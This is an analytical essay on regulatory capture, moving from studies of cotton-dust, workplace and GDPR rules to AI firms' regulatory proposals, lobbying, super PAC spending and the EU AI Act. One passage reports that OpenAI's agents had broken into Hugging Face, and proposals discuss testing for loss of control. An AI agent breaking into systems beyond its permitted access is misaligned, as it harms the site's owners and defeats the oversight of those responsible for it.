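In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited textile workers' exposure to cotton dust, which can cause a disabling lung disease. Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, argued that such a rule can raise an industry's profits by limiting output and burdening some firms more than others. They reported that textile shares rose when the Supreme Court upheld the standard in 1981. They found a similar gain for owners of copper, lead and zinc smelters after a 1973 ruling made it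 harder to build competing smelters by restricting new pollution in areas with clean air.

*The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards* (Hughes, Magat and Ricks, 1986) examined share prices at the major events in the standard's development. No single event had a statistically significant effect. Together, the events suggested that investors expected the rule to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected. Hughes and colleagues saw no advantage for larger cotton firms.

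The two results could both be right. By 1981 some mills had probably already bought the equipment they needed to comply, so a ruling that made slower rivals spend the same amount would have benefited them. The rule as a whole could still have cost them more than it brought in. A study of the last event alone would then show a gain, while a study of the whole sequence would show a loss or no effect.

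Even if some mills did gain, the textile industry's trade association asked the Supreme Court to overturn the standard. The smelter ruling came from a lawsuit by the Sierra Club, an environmental group. Neither group of apparent winners seems to have brought about the rule that helped it. In 2000 OSHA reviewed the dust standard and found that the disease had become much rarer and that compliance had cost far less than forecast, so the public was probably better off.

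### Workplace and environmental rules

In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas looked beyond single rules to the effects of OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency on wages and profits in American manufacturing. They separated the direct effect, which is what a firm spends to comply, from the indirect effect, which is what it gains because its competitors find compliance harder or face stricter enforcement.

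Bartel and Thomas found that the indirect effect could outweigh the direct one for large, unionised firms in the older industrial states of the North. Smaller, non-union firms in the South and West tended to lose. This pattern is consistent with the theory of raising rivals' costs, and Bartel and Thomas noted that the groups that gained had a motive to support the agencies.

A motive isn't a cause, though, and wages and profits don't include the injuries and pollution that the rules prevented.

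### European privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is more like a broad AI safety mandate than a dust limit is. It covers nearly every industry and requires "appropriate" security measures without always specifying them.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside vendors that supplied their advertising and tracking tools. Shortly after the law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer vendors for European visitors and were more likely to drop small ones. Concentration in the vendor market, measured by adding up the squares of the firms' market shares, rose by 17 per cent. On this measure, a market split 50, 30 and 20 per cent scores 0.38, and one split 60 and 40 per cent scores 0.52. Google and Facebook increased their relative shares the most. Across all vendors the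 changes had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely.

In a 2022 working paper, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente compared firms in 61 countries that depended more or less on European customers. They estimated that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) cut profits by 8 per cent and sales by 2 per cent at the firms more exposed to it. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average percentage, while large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

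Mert Demirer and his co-authors studied seven years of records from a cloud-computing company. They found that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) led European firms to store 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and do 15 per cent less processing. They would expect reductions of this size if the law had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent.

The largest technology companies therefore gained ground on smaller ones, at least for a time. The largest companies don't appear to have brought about the law, since they lobbied heavily to weaken it while it was a bill. None of these studies puts a value on privacy. A 26 per cent fall in stored data is a loss to firms, but it may also be what the legislators wanted.

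### What the cases show

| Case | Did a private group gain? | Did it cause the rule or decision? | Was the public worse off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline entry and fares | Yes, though shareholders kept little | Partly | Yes |
| Trucking certificates | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| 737 MAX certification | Boeing expected to, then lost heavily | Partly, including by deception | Yes |
| 1962 drug law | Yes, large firms | No good evidence | Disputed |
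| Cotton-dust standard | Disputed | No, the industry sued to stop it | Probably not |
| Workplace and environmental rules | Yes, some large firms | Not shown | Not measured |
| GDPR | Yes, relative to small firms | No, they lobbied against much of it | Not measured |

The drug law, the workplace and environmental rules and the GDPR show only that private parties gained, and the cotton-dust standard may not show even that. Citing these four as evidence of capture means inferring it from who benefited, which Carpenter and Moss warn against. The cases are better evidence that safety and privacy rules can accidentally weaken small competitors, which a legislator could reasonably worry about without alleging capture.

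### How far this applies to AI

The strongest evidence of capture comes from airlines and trucking, where the agencies controlled prices and entry, which had little to do with safety. Studies cited by GAO found that economic regulation had little effect on airline safety, and the 1978 law left the FAA's safety rules in place. Congress could therefore abolish the Civil Aeronautics Board without giving up any protection from crashes. Abolishing a test for dangerous AI models might also lower prices and speed up releases, but it could allow an accident that the test would have prevented.

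The test an agency applies also affects how easily established firms can oppose newcomers. Under "public convenience and necessity", a newcomer had to show that the market needed it, and a firm already serving the market could always argue that it wasn't needed. A safety regulator asks whether a product is dangerous, which gives established firms less to object to. The difference would shrink if an AI agency could consider whether the benefits of another advanced model justified its risks, because a leading AI developer could then argue, much as the airlines did, that customers already had what they needed.

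The comparison with AI holds more closely for delay. The Board kept World Airways out for years without ever finding anything wrong with its proposal, and an AI regulator could do the same to a lagging developer by never scheduling its test. Delay would also do damage faster in AI, because a model may be obsolete after waiting even one year for approval, while a route from New York to Los Angeles is still worth flying after six.

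The 737 MAX is the closest precedent for the technical side of AI regulation, because Boeing knew far more about the plane than the Federal Aviation Administration did, and Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. Aircraft regulators at least had decades of crash investigations to learn from, and they could ground a plane, whereas nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

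The effects of AI regulation may also be harder to measure than the effects of the Board's regulation. Keeler and GAO could estimate what passengers were losing because California and Texas had airlines outside the Board's control. If a federal AI law overrides the states, and developers release the same models everywhere, no state will offer a similar comparison. Foreign developers could provide a rough benchmark for price and speed of release, but they would be a poor guide to safety because a dangerous model released abroad can also do harm in the United States.

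## What rules have AI companies asked for, and whom would they help?

Since 2023, people who run AI companies have asked governments for a pause, a licensing agency, disclosure laws and compulsory testing. Several of these requests would have held back a competitor, and critics have taken that as proof that this was the aim. We can test that claim by comparing each request with the requester's market position at the time and working out which developers would have had to comply.

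### A pause and a licence

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier, and nobody else had a better model. Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left, signed the letter. He incorporated a competitor, xAI, the same month and announced it in July.

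The pause would have suited xAI well. It applied only to systems above a level that OpenAI had reached and xAI hadn't, so xAI could have hired staff, bought chips and trained its first models without breaking it. But Musk had been warning about AI since at least 2014, long before he founded xAI. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell also signed the letter, and neither ran a rival developer.

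Two months later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to take licences away. OpenAI was the clear leader, so the theory of entry barriers would predict this request. Newcomers would have needed permission to build what OpenAI already sold. Altman added that the rules shouldn't slow down small start-ups or open-source projects. A high threshold would have exempted most of them, but not any that improved enough to compete with OpenAI at the top of the market.

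OpenAI later stopped asking for licensing. In March 2025, Axios (2025) reported that top AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and for beating China. That May, Altman told senators that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing models would be "disastrous". OpenAI may have changed its position because several companies had nearly caught up by then, leaving it less of a lead for a licence to protect, or because the new president disliked AI regulation.

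### Two California bills

S.B. 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Few start-ups could have reached either figure. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to limit the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI was building a huge data centre in Memphis and would have had to comply.

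Three of the largest developers opposed the bill, which suggests it was not a scheme by large developers to keep out small ones. The split looks more like the contest within an industry that Salop and colleagues described. Musk backed the bill even though it would have cost him money, but he was suing OpenAI at the time and may have expected it to cost OpenAI more.

Anthropic endorsed the narrower S.B. 53 in September 2025. OpenAI didn't, and had asked Newsom to treat developers that signed similar federal or European commitments as already complying. Anthropic could support the law with little extra work because it already published most of what the law required, but so did its main rivals. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar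 disclosure policies.

S.B. 53 would also have done little to help Anthropic compete with OpenAI. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at nearly $4.5 billion in July 2025, less than half of OpenAI's. Any fixed cost of compliance would therefore have taken a larger share of Anthropic's revenue. Amodei had also opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation, even though the ban would have spared Anthropic the duties in S.B. 53.

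### What Anthropic proposed in June 2026

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure was no longer enough. He said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that frontier models pose real risks to cybersecurity, and that biological risks might soon follow. He wanted the government to regulate frontier models somewhat like the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block models that fail.

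Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published with the essay, gives the details. The framework would apply to developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model, but only if their annual AI revenue is above $500 million or their annual budget for AI research and development is above $1 billion. They would test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would also publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it.

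A government agency could act if a developer skipped these steps, if the evaluator lacked independence, skill, time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, stop further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offered several ways to limit this power, including making the agency go to court and forbidding it to act on its own assessment of the risk.

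Like the House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, the framework combines a short list of harms with an open-ended standard, in this case "significant risk".

### Who would have to comply?

A start-up can reach the framework's compute threshold of 10^25 calculations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its top speed does about 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, so reaching the threshold takes about 7 million chip-hours, which cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. The exemption for start-ups therefore depends almost entirely on the revenue and spending limits.

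Those limits don't exempt every start-up. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. A company like that would have to comply in any year when it spent more than $1 billion on research and trained a large enough model. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a $400 million research budget wouldn't have to comply, even if its model was just as capable.

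For open-weight models, developers often publish enough information for an outsider to estimate the computing used. A common approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of calculations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces in the training data. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion pieces, which gives 3.8 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model on which DeepSeek built the system that alarmed American investors in early 2025, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces. That gives 3.3 × 10^24, about a third of Anthropic's threshold.

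| Developer | More than 10^25 FLOP? | Large enough by revenue or spending? | Would the framework apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start-up | Sometimes | No | No |
| Start-up spending over $1 billion a year | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Mid-sized developer below both limits | Often | No | No |
| OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes, through spending | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, through spending | Yes |
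| DeepSeek, judging by V3 | No | Unclear | No |
| Large Chinese groups such as Alibaba | Depends on the model | Probably | Only if US law can reach them |

The entries for Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies are estimates from public reports, and newer Chinese models may well exceed the threshold. Still, leaving out a cheap rival like DeepSeek would make little sense for a company that designed the framework to protect its sales. Mid-sized developers gain most from the thresholds, because they could compete with Anthropic without paying for the same tests.

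The framework is harder on large open-weight developers. It doesn't ban open models, but its test for whether a model is dangerous takes account of safeguards, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove. The agency also couldn't restrict use of a model that thousands of people had already copied. If Meta released the weights of its most capable model, the framework would therefore pose a greater risk to it than to OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep theirs private. This part of the proposal best fits the charge of protecting incumbents, although the safety argument for it is also strong.

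### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety regulation based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). It asked for common testing standards, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and compulsory incident reports, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, also lists mandatory evaluations before a model's release.

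OpenAI had released its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, a week earlier. A company whose best product is already on sale loses the least from a new requirement before release, like the leader in the invented case of the three developers. But the request came weeks after the public learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A company in that position might want regulation because the incident frightened it, or because it expected Congress to act anyway and hoped to influence the result.

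OpenAI said the rules should apply only to the handful of companies that build the most powerful models and shouldn't restrict open models. This is hard to combine with rules based on capability. Suppose a small company releases an open-weight model as capable as last year's best. Congress could exempt it only by making the rules also depend on the developer's size or how it distributes its models. Otherwise, the rules would cover more than the handful of companies OpenAI described. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) notes that OpenAI didn't back a specific federal bill, so we can't tell who would have had to comply.

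OpenAI did back four California bills the same day, including some it hadn't supported before. Newsom signed two of them that day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, so OpenAI's endorsement can hardly have affected them. Those two set up a system to recognise and register auditors, and Diario TI points out that the first, S.B. 813, doesn't require developers to hire one. A third puts duties on companies that make synthetic DNA. Only the fourth, on children's safety and companion chatbots, seems likely to have cost OpenAI much, and only if the bill's definition covered its products. The endorsements are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI will accept expensive rules.

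### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

On 12 September, three days after OpenAI's announcement, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Alberto summarises its three stages in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*: independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support.

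Coordination of this kind is commercially attractive because, if all the leading developers slow down together, each can sell its current model for longer before it has to pay for the next one. Competitors who agree on this privately may be breaking antitrust law, and Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) soon advised laboratories on this risk in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*. A statute could impose the same delay lawfully. The public would lose some competition but gain the extra time for safety research that Amodei wanted.

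Amodei followed this with five principles for legislation on 30 November, 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. As the Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he wants:

- risk assessments that cover training and internal use as well as release
- compulsory tests by government agencies or licensed outside bodies
- evaluators inside companies with access like that of employees
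- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable new model may help improve future models
- a power to block training or use when a model's capabilities pass set limits and its safeguards haven't kept up

The wait is the easiest of these to cost. Let W be its length in days, s₀ the speed of research with the help of the old model, and s₁ the speed with the new one. The delay to research is

W × (1 − s₀/s₁)

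If the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI and the new one makes it twice as fast, a 90-day wait for the new model delays research by only nine days, because researchers keep using the old model. If the new model makes research 3.6 times as fast, the wait delays research by 45 days.

The developer that makes the largest jump, which will often be the leader, therefore loses the most time under the rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which in the same two examples would set it back 1.4 and 7 days. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic's version covers only new models that advance the frontier and exempts safety work. If Congress copied that definition, a laggard could put each new model to work immediately, because none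 of them would advance the frontier. Meta or xAI would benefit whenever they were behind.

Chinese developers would gain too, unless they also had to wait. Amodei estimates that the leading US laboratories are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than a year ahead of Chinese developers, so a 45-day wait matters. He asks Congress to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres and act against distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model. These measures would protect Anthropic from cheap competition. They would also address the most common objection to an American slowdown, that Chinese developers would benefit, which Amodei would have needed to address even if he had no interest in Anthropic's sales.

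The fifth principle looks better for Anthropic. A company with better safeguards than its competitors would pass the limits sooner, and Anthropic has spent years building a reputation for safety. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He says Anthropic has written one safety framework to satisfy S.B. 53 and keeps another for its real decisions. If careless companies can meet the rules on paper, careful ones will bear most of the cost, and Anthropic would have helped raise its own costs instead of its rivals'.

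### The accusations

David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was damaging start-ups by encouraging state regulation. Amodei replied that S.B. 53's main duties did not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

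Amodei was right about S.B. 53's effect on start-ups. A start-up that used less than 10^26 FLOP to train its models had no duties under the law, and one above that threshold with less than $500 million in revenue had only the lighter ones. But Sacks was also complaining about state regulation in general, and Anthropic's support for one law with an exemption doesn't show what other states will require.

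Critics repeated the charge in 2026. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) argued that large firms can absorb compliance costs and influence common standards more easily than new competitors. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, said that regulating laboratories with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out. The conservative site Hot Air made a different objection in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), claiming that Amodei's plan would hand control to evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

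The June thresholds would exempt nearly all start-ups, so the rules wouldn't shut them out. A stronger objection is that the thresholds could change. Under Anthropic's framework, an agency would review them at least once a year and might replace computing power with a measure of capability. Mowshowitz describes a similar dispute over the FRONTIER Act in *AI #179 Part 2*, where one critic accepted that the bill wouldn't kill open-source AI but called it awful because the regulator could change the thresholds. Congress could meet this objection by writing the revenue and spending limits into the statute, but a small company with a dangerous model would then stay exempt until Congress acted again.

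Another critic complained that the September essay left out companies' liability for the harm they cause. The omission would matter because a firm might accept regulation in exchange for immunity from lawsuits. But Anthropic's June framework had already said that following federal rules shouldn't protect a developer from liability under state law, and the November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, says regulation "should not weaken" existing liability.

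The accusers have interests too. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm has invested in many technology start-ups, and Le Pogam runs a start-up himself. According to Alberto, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies". The Chinese companies it was defending would lose from the export controls he wants. The Blaze and Hot Air have no obvious commercial stake, but they generally oppose this kind of regulation. These interests don't make the accusations false, just as Anthropic's financial interest doesn't make its warnings false.

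Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Such a ban would take away far more of Anthropic's future business than a 90-day wait would.

### Why a good fit proves little

A company that cares only about profit will propose rules that suit it. A company that sincerely worries about AI will often do the same, because it has already adopted the practices it thinks everyone should follow. Suppose the first kind makes a self-serving proposal 90 per cent of the time and the second kind 60 per cent. An observer who starts at even odds should then move only slightly:

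odds of a selfish motive = 1 × 0.9/0.6 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 that the company is selfish equal a probability of 60 per cent. Suppose the company also supports a rule that would cost it a lot, and that a selfish company would do this 10 per cent of the time and a sincere one 50 per cent. The odds then fall to 1.5 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.3, or a probability of 23 per cent. The percentages are invented, and real companies have mixed motives, but the calculation shows why a company's support for a rule that would cost it a lot is better evidence of its motives than its support for a rule that suits it.

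Some evidence of this kind favours Anthropic. It asked for a wait several times longer than its own, for continued liability, and for the government to have the power to stop its products. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. At the time, according to Freedom Bunker, Google had released four frontier models since mid-October.

This evidence is limited, because a company loses nothing by asking for an expensive rule that Congress never passes. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on the Bulgarian site Actualno, reports that Anthropic had released its newest frontier models earlier in November, so it had new products to sell during the delay. A reputation for caution may also attract customers and staff.

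A second kind of strong evidence comes from comparing what a company says in public with what its lobbyists ask for in private. A leak in October 2026 made this comparison possible for Anthropic.

### The draft bill

Anthropic had been showing a draft bill to a few congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Politico reported on the draft on 16 October, and Anthropic said the bill put the June framework into practice. The bill's terms differed slightly from the framework's.

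| | June framework | October draft | 30 November essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Congress should override them only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Overrides those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | States should be free to go further in most areas |
| Risk that justifies blocking a model | "Significant" risk of catastrophe | Foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable" risk |
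| Who can block it | An agency, possibly only through a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, under a set procedure |

The draft also allowed a model to be blocked for only three of the framework's four risks, leaving out automated research. Its figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from California law, and Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) also found them in the June House draft by Obernolte and Trahan. California uses them to define the risks that a developer must plan for. Under Anthropic's draft, however, a court would have had to find an imminent danger of that size before it could stop a model. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no disclosed incident has yet caused damage on that scale.

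In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz accused Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety. He also quoted a milder judgment from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Bullock's main reasons were that the draft gave officials almost no power to write rules and less power to shut a model down in an emergency.

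Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that some members of Congress wouldn't vote for a bill unless it restrained regulation in some way, and that Anthropic would revise the section on state laws to better match its June framework. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that federal regulation is most likely when an industry fears a growing number of state requirements more than any single federal rule, which gives his argument some historical support.

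Bullock suggested another explanation for the weak shutdown power, which is that a president could abuse a stronger one against an AI company they disliked. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February. On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered Amodei's call for stronger government powers. Two days later, US export controls forced Anthropic to cut off access to two of its own models until 1 July, as The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* recounts. The October draft would have barred every federal body except a court from suspending a model.

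The leak is the best available evidence of a gap between Anthropic's public and private positions, but it doesn't support Sacks's accusation. Anthropic's lobbyists asked for a regulator that would find it hard to stop any company, including Anthropic, whereas a market leader trying to keep out competitors would have asked for a strong regulator and rules that reached smaller companies. Cimino has promised new language on state laws, and his revised text will show whether the lobbyists have adopted the position Amodei took on 30 November.

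## Could capture make AI safety rules too weak?

AI policy experts worried about weak rules long before Anthropic's October draft. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with such experts about industry influence on American policy. Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none at all. Companies' use of AI policy against competitors came up in only three interviews, although most public accusations of capture are about that.

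### What the 17 interviews found

The researchers held the interviews online in January and February 2024. They spoke to one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, and ten experts or groups from think tanks, advocacy organisations and a foundation in the United States and Europe. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Each expert saw a list of ways an industry can influence policy and picked those they thought mattered most in AI.

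| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) | What the experts described |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies warn of an "arms race" with China, or steer officials toward some risks and away from others |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and panels with officials |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university laboratories, which also depend on them for computing power |
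| Information management | 9 | Companies withhold details of their models and publicise flattering examples |
| Status | 7 | Officials defer to famous executives and to people who build AI |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for sponsored articles and co-host media events |

These counts show which channels the experts thought were important, not how much influence passes through each. The sample was small and not random, and the researchers asked only about harmful influence by companies, so we can't use the study to estimate how often industry advice improved a policy. Most of the experts did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy.

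The interviews also took place before any general-purpose AI rules were in force in the United States, Britain or the EU. One expert said that AI companies weren't trying to build regulatory barriers because they hadn't commercialised their products successfully. That reason no longer holds because the leading developers now earn billions of dollars a year. Another expert thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars, which is still a reasonable point about the very top of the market.

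Later research gives mixed support to the worry about information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, compared with about nine for a civil society comment of the same length. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the rate of businesses. These results would not be expected if companies were using comments to flood officials with technical material.

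Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone provide little evidence of information capture. But their analysis left out reports that commenters attached, and counting citations doesn't measure what a developer tells officials in a meeting. A developer's real advantage is knowledge of its own unpublished test results, which it doesn't need to cite.

### Lobbying and election money

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 per cent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 per cent of them, according to a count by Cheng and Tanglis that Wei and colleagues cite. AI developers still disclosed modest sums. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta reported about $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its lobbying, not just AI.

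Election spending soon far exceeded that. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. It backs candidates in both parties who want one national framework for AI rather than a patchwork of state rules, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Candidates it has backed include Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the June House draft.

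The other side also raised money. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act in the state assembly and ran for Congress, losing in June. Federal election records show that one committee in the Leading the Future network spent over $8 million against him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) tracked both networks' spending. *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) puts the total at $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million spent supporting or opposing Bores.

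The general election went badly for Leading the Future, which had spent only $7.4 million on those races by 26 October. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost. The South Carolina candidate had received over $2 million, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, though the network put most of its money into candidates already expected to win. Democrats did well across the country that day, so we can infer little from these defeats about what voters thought of the money or of AI.

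The spending may matter more by deterring legislators from introducing bills. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns for technology regulation, argued that the network wanted to frighten legislators away from AI safety altogether. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide to work on something else, and no election result would show it. It is also not always clear who is paying. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges breaks disclosure rules.

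### Overriding state laws

Much of this money concerns whether Congress should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The order can't repeal state laws, so companies that want uniform rules still need Congress or the courts.

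In the longer version of their study, Wei and colleagues list federal policies that override better state ones among the possible results of capture. Whether an override fits that description depends on what replaces the state law. The public may gain protection if Congress replaces S.B. 53 with compulsory testing, but blocking S.B. 53 without replacing it would remove a duty from developers and place none on anyone else.

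There is also a legitimate case for uniform rules. If a company had to file ten different state reports a year at $100,000 each, it would spend $1 million, which would matter far more to a start-up than to Google. This argument is stronger for state laws on hiring or chatbots than for the frontier laws in California and New York, which already exempt most start-ups. A campaign that cites start-ups' costs to attack the frontier laws would mainly help large developers.

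### The White House accord

The clearest recent example of self-policing is the accord that Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). If one of the companies dismissed the external auditor it had promised to have, no official could fine it under the accord.

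Some critics had expected something like this. Shortly before the signing, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, quoted Conrad Stosz, a former head of the federal centre that tests AI models. He said the companies were promising to set their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators, rather than asking for more oversight from that centre. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, thought the companies' warnings served to "dissipate and redirect" the political will for stronger action.

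Stosz now works for an evaluator that could gain or lose business depending on how companies arrange their audits. His description also doesn't fit everything the companies asked for. OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules three weeks before the signing, and Anthropic had proposed in June that an agency should be able to stop releases. Both signed an accord much weaker than their own proposals. To show that it resulted from capture, a critic would need evidence that the companies had persuaded the government to settle for it. Trump may not have needed persuading, since he had already dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax".

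### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

In the EU, which did pass a binding law, companies lobbied over its contents. In 2023, 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI were with industry, according to figures that one of Wei's experts cited. Companies tried to widen the exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold for the heaviest duties. Cédric O, a former French digital minister with a stake in the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company.

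OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels shows why a company's public support for regulation isn't enough to judge what rules it wants. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. Both positions suited OpenAI, though they don't strictly contradict each other, since a company can favour licences for future models and object to the EU's category for current ones.

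The companies got part of what they wanted. The Act exempts many openly licensed systems, as Google had asked in 2021, and it doesn't classify general-purpose models as high-risk by default. But it does impose duties on every provider of such models, which several governments and companies had resisted.

The code of practice, which explains how developers can meet those duties, came out in July 2025. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study led from Trinity College Dublin, Birhane, Angius and colleagues write that the drafters diluted the code at each stage until protections for human rights became optional. The final code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers have more freedom to decide how to handle risks to fundamental rights. Industry took part in drafting the code, but Meta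 refused to sign it, so it can't have given every company what it wanted.

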